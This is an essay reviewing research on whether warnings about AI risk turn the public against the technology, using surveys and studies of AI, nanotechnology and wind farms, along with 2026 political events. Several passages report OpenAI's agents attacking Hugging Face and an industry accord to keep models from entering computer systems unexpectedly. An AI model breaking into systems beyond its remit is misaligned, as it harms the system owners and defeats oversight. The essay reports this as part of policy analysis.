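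*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style constant. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

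The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June, on a five-point scale. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 in February and 0.12 in June, although the June increase may be due to chance after correcting for the number of tests. Participants in every group still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely.

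The May experiment gave one result that fits the *Nature* editorial. People who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction the P value was 0.051, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger June experiment instead estimated a rise of 0.11, well within what chance would produce. A rough calculation from that estimate and its P value puts the true effect between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4, which would exclude a fall as large as the one in May. The June participants were all American, though, so British readers could still show an effect.

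So an individual who worries about extinction does not seem to stop worrying about bias. But newspapers have limited front-page space and legislative committees have limited time for hearings, so one risk could still displace another there. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people describe AI, likewise treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Reading five headlines in a survey also may not have the same effect as hearing about extinction for three years.

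Another reason for advocates to hesitate is that extinction may be a poor subject for mobilising people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups.

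Two of the authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public about AI, so they had good reason to find out which messages work, but they may also have hoped for a particular answer. The method only ranks the messages, so it cannot show whether the bottom one fails to move people or moves them slightly less than the top one. Nobody in the survey had to sign or write anything, either. The study's own focus groups also suggest caution about the top-ranked message. People cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

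The paper also discusses an apparent counterexample: *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, affected public opinion even though its subject was annihilation. The paper's explanation is that viewers could picture the destruction, because they had seen photographs of Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. If that is right, warnings about extinction may do better once AI has done something frightening that people can picture. The survey took place before the AI incidents of 2026, so its ranking may already be out of date.

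Soares's evidence is compatible with this survey because he mostly reported conversations with officials and prominent people. An advocate could reasonably talk about extinction with a senator and about jobs with the senator's voters. She would then have to hope that voters who mobilised over jobs would support a law meant to prevent extinction.

### Opposition as a brake

Some advocates might not mind which harm people mobilised over. One argument from 2023 was that anger about AI could slow its development more than any regulation would, through moral stigma. People treat a harmful thing as evil in order to limit its spread, and they extend the judgement to anyone associated with it. Lost jobs, sexual uses of AI or an act of violence committed with it could each trigger this stigma, and the public might come to see AI research as shameful work.

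The effects would then spread to the people AI development depends on. Talented engineers would take other well-paid jobs that did not embarrass their families. Investors would avoid AI companies as some now avoid tobacco, and suppliers would worry about their own reputations. Legislators would find it easier to ban what their voters already condemned. All of this could happen without the public understanding how a machine might escape control, so an advocate could benefit from anger about chatbots and children without mentioning superintelligence. Yudkowsky's 2000 plan was meant to avoid this sort of opposition.

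But stigma is hard to direct at specific activities. People angry about lost jobs may restrict where companies can use AI but leave them free to keep developing more powerful systems in private. Shame also works best on the most conscientious engineers, and if they leave first, those who remain may be less careful. Stigma in one country could also move the work to another, which is why the argument assumes a global backlash.

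So far, dislike of AI is much easier to find than the consequences the argument predicts. Transformer cites an NBC News poll in which American voters' net opinion of AI was worse than their opinion of Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that carries out deportations. The poll shows disapproval, but the stigma the argument describes would lead engineers to turn down jobs at AI companies and investors to turn down shares in them.

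### Alarm before organisation

The 2023 argument was about a peaceful movement, and it included the claim that violence nearly always damages the cause it is meant to serve. In the early hours of 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, which he was allegedly trying to break into. Officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack that listed other AI executives and their home addresses. He had written online about the risk of extinction from AI, and had reportedly posted 34 messages in a public chat group run by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Within two days, police also arrested two people for shooting at the house, then released them during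 the investigation. They were reportedly not connected to the first man.

Transformer argued that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of safety advocates telling people that AI might kill everyone before building a broad movement that gave frightened people something to do. For years advocates had preferred private meetings with researchers, executives and policymakers, which on this view left plenty of public anger for other people to organise. A protest against the AI race in San Francisco that March drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, but many strangers on social media applauded the attack, and some asked how to pay the suspects' bail.

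One attack is very thin evidence for a claim about order. The suspect had in fact found a peaceful organisation, and nobody knows how many other frightened people took up petitions instead of violence. The article's comparison with climate change is somewhat better evidence. Climate activists spent decades telling the public that the stakes were existential, and violence against oil executives did not grow in proportion. Warnings of catastrophe therefore do not reliably lead to attacks, at least where people have a large movement to join. But climate change is slower, and someone who believes that everyone will die within three years may have less patience with petitions.

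What advocates say about remedies matters too. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him, after clips surfaced in which he called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the AI race. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down.

The commentator Anton Leicht rejects the idea of a popular movement. He thinks a badly run one could ruin safety advocates' two assets, the credibility of their experts and the public's vague support for regulation. A coalition has to fight for what its members want. If they joined because of a nearby data centre or a child's use of a chatbot, preventing extinction may be the first demand the coalition gives up. Alex McCoy, who works for the political advocacy group Humans First, replies that Congress will legislate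 on AI in any case, and that the law will reflect the groups that took part.

Leicht seems right about what coalitions do, but he assumes that extinction has a secure place on the agenda to lose. MIRI appears to have concluded that it had no such place. According to Transformer, MIRI's leaders had for decades regarded persuading the general public as a distraction. But in February 2026 Soares and Yudkowsky hosted Senator Bernie Sanders, best known for attacking billionaires, at their Berkeley offices, and in March Soares spoke at the San Francisco protest.

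### What insiders obtained in 2026

In July 2026 a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" came from inside the AI laboratories. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work within the companies, the companies coordinate on the speed of development, and governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to taking in evaluators whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk, whose company also develops AI, posted "Dario is right", as the news agency ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*.

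These warnings were remarkable because they came from the people doing the work, though they were late in the sense that OpenAI already thought an automated AI researcher was near. The speakers were hard to dismiss as cranks, but a listener might wonder whether a company that is ahead would benefit from everyone slowing down.

President Trump at first said no. The news site Axios reported that by 14 September he had said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Insiders also briefed Congress, and the Associated Press reported that Altman and Amodei addressed the United Nations Security Council on 23 September.

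The same day, Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and Representative Greg Casar followed in the House on 24 September. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) placed the bills amid calls for a pause from industry and government. The bills went much further than Amodei had. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) describes the House version, which would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and halt the training of advanced systems until the department had staff and safety rules. An advanced system would generally be one that took at least 10²⁵ computing operations to train. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. Both bills went to committee. Neither had become law by November, when Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor, called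 for Democrats to take up a pause and a ban on day one.

The administration chose voluntary measures. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House issued an executive order alongside it, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). After meeting the companies' leaders, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The people it would approach included consumers and religious organisations as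 well as AI companies (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*).

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies that signed the accord agreed at a meeting on 3 December to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They were also to announce how they would monitor their models and keep them from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". By 31 January 2027 they were to have minimum standards for these controls, and would aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance. None of these milestones limits how fast a company may develop AI, which was the point of the essay's title.

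Binding rules remained out of reach even after the Democrats' large victory in the November elections. Wiblin gives them at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so a strong bill would need around 40 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Wiblin thought a bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but that an override would be very hard at current levels of concern.

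### Did the warnings cause the response?

We can't tell from these dates whether the president gave the insiders half of what they wanted because they kept speaking out after he refused. Too much else happened in the same weeks. In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. An election was approaching, and the Sanders bill gave both the White House and the companies a reason to prefer something milder. Any of these could have produced the accord without Amodei's essay. The Hugging Face attack could also have prompted both the essay and the accord without either influencing the other.

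Wiblin judges that the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress. Even if he is right, the credit is divided between an accident and an insider's warning. He offers this as an informed observer, without a method for separating the causes.

The accord's content is a slightly better guide to what prompted it than its date. The promise to keep models out of computer systems they were not expected to enter looks like a response to the Hugging Face attack. The external auditors resemble Amodei's evaluators, but the idea is obvious enough that officials might have thought of it themselves. The insiders got nothing from the White House on the pace of development, the subject on which their warnings were most distinctive.

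A warning from the heads of the leading companies, backed by a real incident, was not enough to produce a binding federal law by early December. Late warnings still had some use, since within three weeks of the essay the companies had made public commitments that journalists and legislators could check. The result was mild for a developer who fears late opposition, because the companies accepted auditors but kept control of their own schedules.

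It is harder to tell whether the warnings of 2023 were premature. An accident changes minds only if people recognise it as a reason to worry and have some idea what to ask for next. Perhaps legislators saw the Hugging Face attack as a warning because advocates had spent three years telling them what one would look like. Or perhaps a swarm of AI agents breaking into a company would have alarmed them anyway. Wiblin expects that Congress and the president won't move much further until another event at least as shocking occurs, and he wants advocates to draft legislation now so that it is ready. If they do, the order of events will again be weak evidence of which part of their work mattered. It would be more informative to check whether legislators whom advocates had briefed before July 2026 were more likely to respond to the attack than similar legislators they had not reached.

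## From hearing about a technology to opposing it

Developers who keep quiet about AI fear that public awareness will lead to lawsuits and bans, and advocates who warn the public often hope that it will. Both assume that people who hear about a technology will come to disapprove of it, and that some of them will then join with others to act. Researchers have studied both steps, mostly for technologies older than today's AI. Many people will disapprove of a technology as soon as someone asks them about it, but very few of them ever act.

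### Do people who know more object more?

Yudkowsky's case for silence assumed that opposition rises as more people learn of a project. Many scientists and governments have assumed roughly the reverse. According to what critics call the "deficit model", people resist nuclear power or genetic engineering because they don't understand it, so teaching them the science should make them more supportive.

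Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008), in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, tested whether knowledge and approval are correlated. They reanalysed the raw data from 193 nationally representative surveys in 40 countries, covering 1989 to 2004. Respondents took a quiz of true-or-false statements, such as "the center of the earth is very hot", and gave their opinions on science in general, or on nuclear power, genetic medicine, genetically modified (GM) food or environmental science. For each attitude in each survey, Allum and colleagues estimated how well quiz scores predicted approval after allowing for age, gender and education, which gave them 499 estimates.

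The average was 0.08, so someone who scored one standard deviation above the mean on the quiz would be 0.08 of a standard deviation more favourable. If both measures follow a bell curve, a person at the 84th percentile for knowledge would be at about the 53rd for approval. The relationship is tiny but robust. When Allum and colleagues added 200 hypothetical results of exactly zero, to allow for surveys they might have missed, the average fell only to 0.05.

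The link between knowledge and approval varied more by topic than by country. General knowledge predicted approval of science as a whole with a coefficient of 0.14, and the figure for nuclear power was not clearly different. For GM food it was about zero, and for environmental science it was slightly negative. Differences between countries accounted for only about 10% of the variation. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) later used a 2018 survey of 144 countries and found a positive correlation between knowledge and attitudes to science in all but one.

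So people who know more science do not, on the whole, object to it more. But a developer who is worried about disclosure is worried about people knowing that his company plans to finish a particular machine in two years. The quizzes tested general facts, such as whether the centre of the earth is hot, and none asked about anything like that plan. Allum and colleagues also avoided claiming that knowledge causes approval.

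Some earlier research suggests that knowledge makes opinions firmer rather than more favorable. One British study found that people who knew a lot about agricultural biotechnology tended to feel either very positive or very negative about it. Another found that better-informed people gave more consistent answers. A developer might reasonably prefer a public with vague opinions to a well-informed one, even if the average opinion is the same in both.

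### The quantity of coverage

In the early 1980s Allan Mazur, later a professor of public affairs at Syracuse University, proposed that the amount of news about a technology turns people against it. Media attention, he suggested, tends to produce "a conservative public bias", meaning a bias towards caution. If so, even balanced articles would hurt a developer, and so would the developer's own publicity if newspapers picked it up. Perhaps a casual reader who sees ten articles about whether something is safe remembers only that people disagree about its safety.

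Gutteling (2005), in *Mazur's hypothesis on technology controversy and media*, points out that Mazur's evidence was indirect. Mazur compared the amount of media coverage of a technology with signs of opposition, such as the size of demonstrations in a given year or the number of threatening letters, and found that they rose together. But journalists cover demonstrations, so the protest may have caused some of the coverage. An accident could also cause both protest and coverage.

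According to Gutteling, people cited the hypothesis for more than twenty years without publishing new data on it. He then tested it on biotechnology, using material from an international research project that let him analyse media content and public reactions together. The data did not support the hypothesis. *Il rischio alimentare in prima pagina* (2017), a study of Italian newspaper coverage of food risks, notes that the few other tests had found only a rather weak relationship between media exposure and public opinion.

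A campaigning film may affect people differently from balanced coverage. In *No Fracking Way!*, Vasi, Walker and colleagues used internet searches, social media posts and newspaper articles from 2010 to 2013 to trace how the documentary *Gasland* reshaped public discussion. Activists used the film against fracking, the practice of breaking up underground rock with high-pressure fluid to release gas. Because *Gasland* took a side, any effect it had on public opinion isn't evidence that balanced coverage has the same effect.

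### The same facts, opposite reactions

An experiment on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, suggests why balanced coverage might matter even if it has little effect on average. In December 2006, Kahan, Braman and colleagues surveyed 1,862 Americans for *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (2008). About 1,500 read only a short neutral definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read two paragraphs in random order, one on its benefits, including stronger materials and cheaper energy, and one on its risks, including invisible spying devices and harm from breathing in tiny particles. Everyone then said whether the risks or the benefits were greater, on a four-point scale where higher numbers favour the benefits.

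The researchers had also measured people's views about how society should be organised. "Hierarchical individualists" are comfortable with authority and think people should mostly look after themselves. "Egalitarian communitarians" dislike inequality and think society should look after its members. Earlier research had found that hierarchical individualists tend to dismiss risks from industry, while egalitarian communitarians tend to take them seriously.

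The two paragraphs barely changed the overall average, which was 2.66 without them and 2.65 with them. Among hierarchical individualists, though, the average was 2.65 without the paragraphs and 2.81 with them, while among egalitarian communitarians it was 2.73 without and 2.57 with. Reading the same facts about nanotechnology led two groups that would otherwise have given similar answers to disagree.

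The differences are small. Even the egalitarian communitarians who read both paragraphs averaged slightly above the scale's midpoint of 2.5, so the experiment did not turn them into opponents of nanotechnology. On average, fewer than 90 people of each of the four cultural types read the paragraphs. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so make statistical significance easier to reach.

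The experiment gives little support to either Mazur or the deficit model, since balanced information moved the average in neither direction. It cannot rule out a modest shift, perhaps a tenth of a point, and reading two paragraphs is very different from seeing years of headlines. If the pattern holds, a developer who publishes a fair account of its project will gain supporters and opponents in similar numbers. The developer would then need to know which group is better organised, which a poll that reports only the average cannot show.

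### Who hears first

Before this experiment, many researchers had concluded from polls that support for nanotechnology would grow as awareness did. Few people had heard of it, but those who had were much more positive about it. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008), the published version of Kahan's paper, describes this prediction as the "familiarity hypothesis".

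Kahan and colleagues found the same correlation. Among people who had heard "some" or "a lot" about nanotechnology, 81% thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of those who had heard little or nothing. But people familiar with nanotechnology were also less worried about nuclear power, private gun ownership and mad cow disease. Learning about nanotechnology would not have reduced their fear of mad cow disease, so something else probably explained both their interest in nanotechnology and their lack of worry. Kahan said that pollsters "have been confusing cause with effect" (Pew Charitable Trusts, *Nanotechnology*, 2008).

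People who hear about a technology early are unusual in other ways too. Kahan and colleagues estimated that a white man with a doctorate and an individualist outlook had a 63% chance of being familiar with nanotechnology, compared with 10% for a Black American who was average in other respects. Yudkowsky's plan to begin with programmers and readers of science fiction would have reached people much more like the man with the doctorate than like the general public.

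This can mislead a developer about the effects of publicity. Suppose that everyone in the survey who had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology then heard about it and kept the opinion they had just given. Approval among people who had heard of it would fall from 81% to 53%, because that group would now include everyone surveyed. The developer might blame its own outreach for the drop, although nobody had changed their mind.

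About 80% of the subjects had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology before the study, but 90% had a view "from the very outset" on whether its risks outweighed its benefits, according to Pew Charitable Trusts (2009). Of those who read only the neutral definition, 36% thought the risks were greater. A developer who stays quiet may therefore only be postponing disapproval that people will form within a minute of hearing about the project.

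### Knowing about AI and wanting rules for it

Research on AI has tended to ask about regulation, which makes it hard to compare with surveys about approval. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025, asking how far they agreed, on a seven-point scale, that AI requires regulation. Support was strong in all seven countries, and stronger among people who knew more about AI and among those who thought it was a high risk. Political ideology and trust in technology firms made no clear difference.

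Respondents also chose between pairs of invented policies. They were 12 percentage points more likely to pick a policy that prioritised safety than one that prioritised innovation. This preference was strongest among people who thought AI was risky and unpredictable and expected it to affect them personally.

People who like a technology may still want rules for it, so this finding does not show that informed people are hostile to AI. Most airline passengers support aircraft inspections, for example, and OpenAI wants some legal duties for AI companies. A survey taken at one time also cannot show that learning about AI made people want regulation. People who were already uneasy about AI may have read more about it, just as people who were already relaxed about risk seem to have read more about nanotechnology. Hoes and Gilardi avoided this problem by assigning headlines at random, but the effects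 they found were small.

In Germany, hearing about AI regulation and wanting it seem to have depended on different things. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed telephone interviews conducted with 1,506 people in June 2023, using a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which answers help to predict others. People's awareness of the European Union's planned AI law depended mainly on whether they looked for information about AI, while their support for legal requirements depended more on whether they thought the planned law was adequate, and on their politics.

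The arrows in the network do not establish what causes what, because Cremaschi and colleagues decided in advance that exposure to information could influence opinions but not the other way around. If Germans were looking for articles about AI because they were worried, there would be no way to see that in the network.

Politics mattered in the German analysis but not in the seven-country one. The German researchers measured politics by voting intention, while Lundgren and Tallberg used left–right ideology, and AI changed a great deal between June 2023 and December 2025. Neither study is a sound basis for predicting whether attitudes to AI will split along political lines as more people learn about it.

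### One movement in twenty communities

Disapproval does a developer little harm until people organise. To find out how often they do, the sociologists Doug McAdam and Hilary Boudet studied places where protest seemed likely, whether or not it had happened. Their book, *Putting Social Movements in their Place* (2012), covers 20 American communities that faced proposals for major energy projects from 2000 to 2005. The federal Environmental Protection Agency regarded each project as a significant environmental risk, and each had to go through a formal public review.

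McAdam's *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?* reports that only one of the 20 communities produced an opposition movement, which was short-lived and tame. Of the 28 protests across all the communities, 24 took place in that one. Nobody was arrested or injured, and nobody damaged any property. In almost a third of the communities, people came to see the project as a welcome source of jobs and economic growth.

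This seriously weakens the idea that disclosure leads directly to opposition. A government agency had publicly declared that these projects posed a risk, and unlike an AI model, the projects had sites and neighbours. If awareness of a possible danger were enough to produce opposition, far more than one movement should have formed.

Twenty communities is a small sample, though. If they had been chosen at random from all such places, one movement in 20 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from well below 1% to about 25%. A "movement" is also a demanding standard, because three neighbours with a good lawyer can hold up a developer's permit without sociologists considering them a movement.

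### Counting contested wind farms

The rate of opposition is higher in a study with a lower threshold and many more projects. *Prevalence and predictors of wind energy opposition in North America* (Stokes, Franzblau and colleagues, 2023) compiled almost 36,000 news articles about wind farms in the United States and Canada between 2000 and 2016. Human readers then counted a project as opposed if it had faced at least one physical protest, court case, attempt to block it through legislation, or critical letter to the editor.

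They found opposition to 197 of 1,184 American projects and 41 of 231 Canadian ones. They also cite a study by Giordono and colleagues of 53 proposed wind farms in the western United States, which found some public opposition to 36% of them but a protest at only 8%.

| Study | Projects or communities | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAdam | 20 American communities facing energy projects | An opposition movement | 5% |
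| Giordono and colleagues | 53 wind farms in the western United States | Any public opposition | 36% |
| Giordono and colleagues | The same 53 wind farms | A protest | 8% |
| Stokes and colleagues | 1,184 American wind farms | Protest, court case, legislation or letters | 17% |
| Stokes and colleagues | 231 Canadian wind farms | The same | 18% |

Some of the differences come from the places and years each study covered, but the definitions also matter. Giordono and colleagues would have reported a figure less than a quarter as large if they had counted only protests.

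The opposition usually involved few people. In articles that gave a figure for protesters, the median was 23 in the United States and 34 in Canada. Polls over the same period typically found that more than 80% of the public supported expanding wind energy. A few dozen people can therefore contest a project that most of the country would approve of, especially by going to court, which doesn't require many people and was the most common tactic in the United States.

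Opposition also became more common, affecting about one wind project in ten in the early 2000s and nearly one in four in 2016, according to Stokes, quoted in Heatmap's *It's Too Easy to Block a Wind Farm in America*. People became more familiar with wind farms over those years, so the increase fits the developer's fear, but turbines were also spreading to new places. These figures cannot test the U-curve, the hypothesis that acceptance falls when a site is proposed and recovers later, because they show how many projects met opposition, not how residents' opinions changed.

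### Why famous protests mislead

Researchers have mostly studied social movements that happened, and usually large ones. Trying to explain whether movements form by looking only at cases where one did is called selecting on the dependent variable. According to *Putting Social Movements in their Place*, anyone who learned about American communities from this research would think they were "awash in protest activity".

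A researcher who studies only the places where movements formed can't tell how often fear leads to one, however carefully he studies them. Suppose companies propose 1,000 projects, and movements form against 50 of them. The researcher visits those 50 sites, finds frightened residents at every one, and concludes that fear produces movements. But residents might be just as frightened at 600 of the other 950 sites, where nobody organised. Fear would then have led to a movement at only 50 of 650 sites, or less than 8%.

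Mazur's early evidence has this weakness because it comes from counting demonstrations, which leaves out any technology that nobody demonstrated against. Mazur himself observes in *Growth of Protest* that officials make thousands of uncontroversial decisions every year about risks and new technologies, from building standards and food inspections to drug approvals. People who worry about a public backlash against AI tend to compare it with nuclear power or GM food, and rarely with the many technologies that the public heard about and accepted.

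The same mistake can exaggerate how much damage opposition does. *Movements Shaping Climate Futures* (2020) maps 649 cases of resistance to energy projects and reports that over a quarter of the contested projects were cancelled, suspended or delayed. A developer who does not yet know whether anyone will object also needs to know how likely opposition is. If 17% of projects met opposition, as for American wind farms, and a quarter of those were cancelled, suspended or delayed, the overall risk would be about 4%. This is only a rough guide, because the two figures come from different sets of projects.

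There may also be a bias in the other direction, because developers try to avoid sites where they expect a fight, and some give up before their project is far enough along to be counted. The American wind data leaned towards projects close to completion. Stokes and colleagues checked another source for missing cases and found 25 more contested projects, nearly all of them cancelled. Adding those would raise the American rate from 17% to about 18%, but nobody knows how many other projects developers dropped early without public notice.

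This matters more for AI than for wind. A company can move a data centre to a friendlier county, and will face less opposition partly because it chose that site, but it can't choose a friendlier public for AI as a whole.

### From a grievance to a campaign

McAdam thinks an objective threat rarely explains why people organise. They first have to agree that something threatens them, which takes a good deal of conversation. They also need a group to act through. Taking over an existing group is much easier than creating one, so a campaign usually starts in a church, a union or a residents' association whose members already trust each other. Finally, they have to do something more disruptive than writing letters.

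An experiment that McAdam describes shows how easily this can fail. Gamson, Fireman and Rytina recruited 33 groups of strangers for what they said was a discussion of community standards. The discussion was about a petrol station owner's dispute with an oil company, and the person running it increasingly pressed participants to make statements that would help the company in court. By the end it was obvious that the company was using them. The participants all had the same grievance but had only just met, and slightly fewer than half of the groups resisted.

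In Montgomery, Alabama, by contrast, the leaders of the bus boycott had the support of the town's established Black ministers, and staying off segregated buses became part of their congregations' Christian duty. McAdam suspects that the standing of the people who ask a group to act matters even more than the message. If so, an AI developer has less reason to worry about a widely read article on superintelligence than about a union leader or a bishop who takes up the subject.

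The wind data are consistent with this. Opposition was more common in areas of the United States with a larger share of White residents, and in richer areas of Canada. These communities may have better access to lawyers and officials. They may also dislike turbines more, which Stokes and colleagues did not measure.

Sometimes an event turns people against a technology they have long known about. In March 1979 a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. People who had lived quietly beside the plant for years organised after the accident, because it had given them a frightening experience in common and an obvious opponent. The sociologist Edward Walsh, who studied these communities, argued in 1981 that such "suddenly imposed grievances" were an exception to a view many sociologists then held, that grievances were too common to explain much and that movements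 depended on money, members and organisation.

McAdam also accepts that a few events are so dramatic that they almost "compel their own interpretation", and gives the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example. But the warning about famous cases applies to Three Mile Island too. An estimate of how often accidents produce movements would have to include the accidents that produced none.

If Walsh is right, a developer gains less from silence than Yudkowsky hoped. Keeping quiet may delay the conversations that slowly build a movement, but it does nothing to prevent an accident. If one happened, residents would learn about the project and its failure on the same day.

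### What might happen to 100,000 people

Suppose that 100,000 people hear about an AI project and 36% of them disapprove, which is the share of Americans in a survey who thought the risks of nanotechnology outweighed its benefits after reading a neutral definition. Suppose also that 10% of those who disapprove care about it a great deal compared with other issues, and that 5% of that group join with others to do something. The 10% and 5% are invented.

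At these rates, 36,000 people disapprove, 3,600 care a great deal and 180 act. Those 180 people are fewer than one in 500 of those who heard, but nearly eight times the median turnout at an American protest against a wind farm. They could cause the developer a lot of trouble if they all live in one county, but they may never meet if they are scattered across the country.

Changing the rates shows where the number of active opponents is most likely to grow:

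| What changes | Disapprove | Care a great deal | Act with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (36%, 10%, 5%) | 36,000 | 3,600 | 180 |
| Disapproval rises to 40% | 40,000 | 4,000 | 200 |
| The share who care a great deal rises to 20% | 36,000 | 7,200 | 360 |
| An existing group takes up the issue, and 15% act | 36,000 | 3,600 | 540 |
| An accident raises all three (50%, 30%, 15%) | 50,000 | 15,000 | 2,250 |

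Because the model multiplies the three rates together, doubling any of them doubles the number of people who act, but some rates have much more room to grow than others. Even if everyone who heard of the project disapproved, the number of active opponents would rise from 180 to only 500. If everyone who already cared a great deal acted, it would rise to 3,600. A developer who tracks only its approval rating, or an advocate who tries only to raise disapproval, is therefore focusing on the rate that can change the outcome least.

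At the rate Yudkowsky guessed, the same audience would also produce 100 helpers for the developer. Whether they outweigh the 180 opponents depends on what each person can do. An engineer who joins early may save the project months of work, while an opponent who wins a court order may delay it by a year.

An average can also hide how unevenly people mobilise. In McAdam and Boudet's study, one community had 24 protests and the other 19 had four between them. Similarly, the average of 180 active opponents per project could arise if all 3,600 of the people who care a great deal acted against one project in 20 and nobody acted against the rest. Most developers would then see no harm from publicity, but the next developer could learn very little about its own risk from their experience.

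## How opposition changes between proposal and completion

The number of contested projects shows how often people object, but a developer two years from completion also needs to know when. Yudkowsky most feared the very end, when his own board might lose its nerve. Research on wind farms suggests that public support is lowest earlier, when a site is being planned, and recovers once the turbines are running. But some projects met their most serious opposition when finished or nearly finished, and a few of those never opened.

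### The low point in the Dutch surveys

The U-curve goes back to surveys by Maarten Wolsink of the University of Amsterdam. In *Attitudes and Expectancies about Wind Turbines and Wind Farms* (1989), he combined 1,587 responses collected from Dutch residents between 1985 and 1988. Support for wind power was lower among residents near a seriously planned project than among those in areas with no project, and it was higher again among those near working turbines.

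Most of these were different people in different places, so the curve is an inference about how a single community would change. Wolsink followed the same residents only around Medemblik, a small town where an unusually large turbine started up in November 1985. Their opinion of wind power rose considerably between May 1985 and June 1986, while opinion in two control groups stayed level. Because the plans already existed when he first surveyed residents, Wolsink interpreted the rise as the return of support lost when the turbine was planned, and he thought it too simple to conclude that the turbine had won people over.

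The dip in support is too small to show that people opposed wind power. Wolsink scored everyone relative to the average Dutch respondent, who moderately supported it, so a score slightly below average could still come from a mild supporter. A project's size also affected support more than its stage did, with wind farms getting less support than single turbines. Devine-Wright (2004), in *Beyond NIMBYism*, reviewed research from several countries and found the same preference for small projects. In one British study, support was highest for farms of fewer than eight turbines. A wind developer worried about its neighbours might gain more by building a smaller project than by changing when it builds.

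Wolsink conducted his "planned" surveys fairly close to completion, which matters when applying the curve to a project's last two years. He first questioned people around Medemblik six months before their turbine started up, and people at Herbayum in November 1988, about a farm due for construction in 1989. Because the surveys compare only three stages, they cannot show whether feeling was worst when the plans appeared or in the final month before start-up. They give a developer some reason to expect opinion to improve once the turbines are running, but no reason to expect little opposition in the year before that.

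An Irish survey of 1,109 people living within 10 km of a wind farm offers some evidence of how opposition changes, because it separated planning from construction. It suggested that the worries that matter most for acceptance are those of people within 2 km and those that arise in the earliest, most uncertain phases of planning. The survey asked whether people would accept more wind farms, so it doesn't directly measure how they felt about the first one. If uncertainty is what troubles people, a wind farm becomes less troubling as its plans become definite. Advanced AI might not, because its developers disagree about what the finished system would do.

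### Why people come round

Two common explanations for the recovery are that people discover their fears were unfounded, or that they simply get used to the project. Noise is a good test of the first, because anyone living near a turbine can go outside and listen. At Delabole in Cornwall, researchers questioned residents about a proposed wind farm in 1990 and again in 1992, six months after it opened. The share who were unconcerned about noise rose from 14% to 80%. A survey around three Welsh wind farms found that support rose from 41% before construction to 66% after it.

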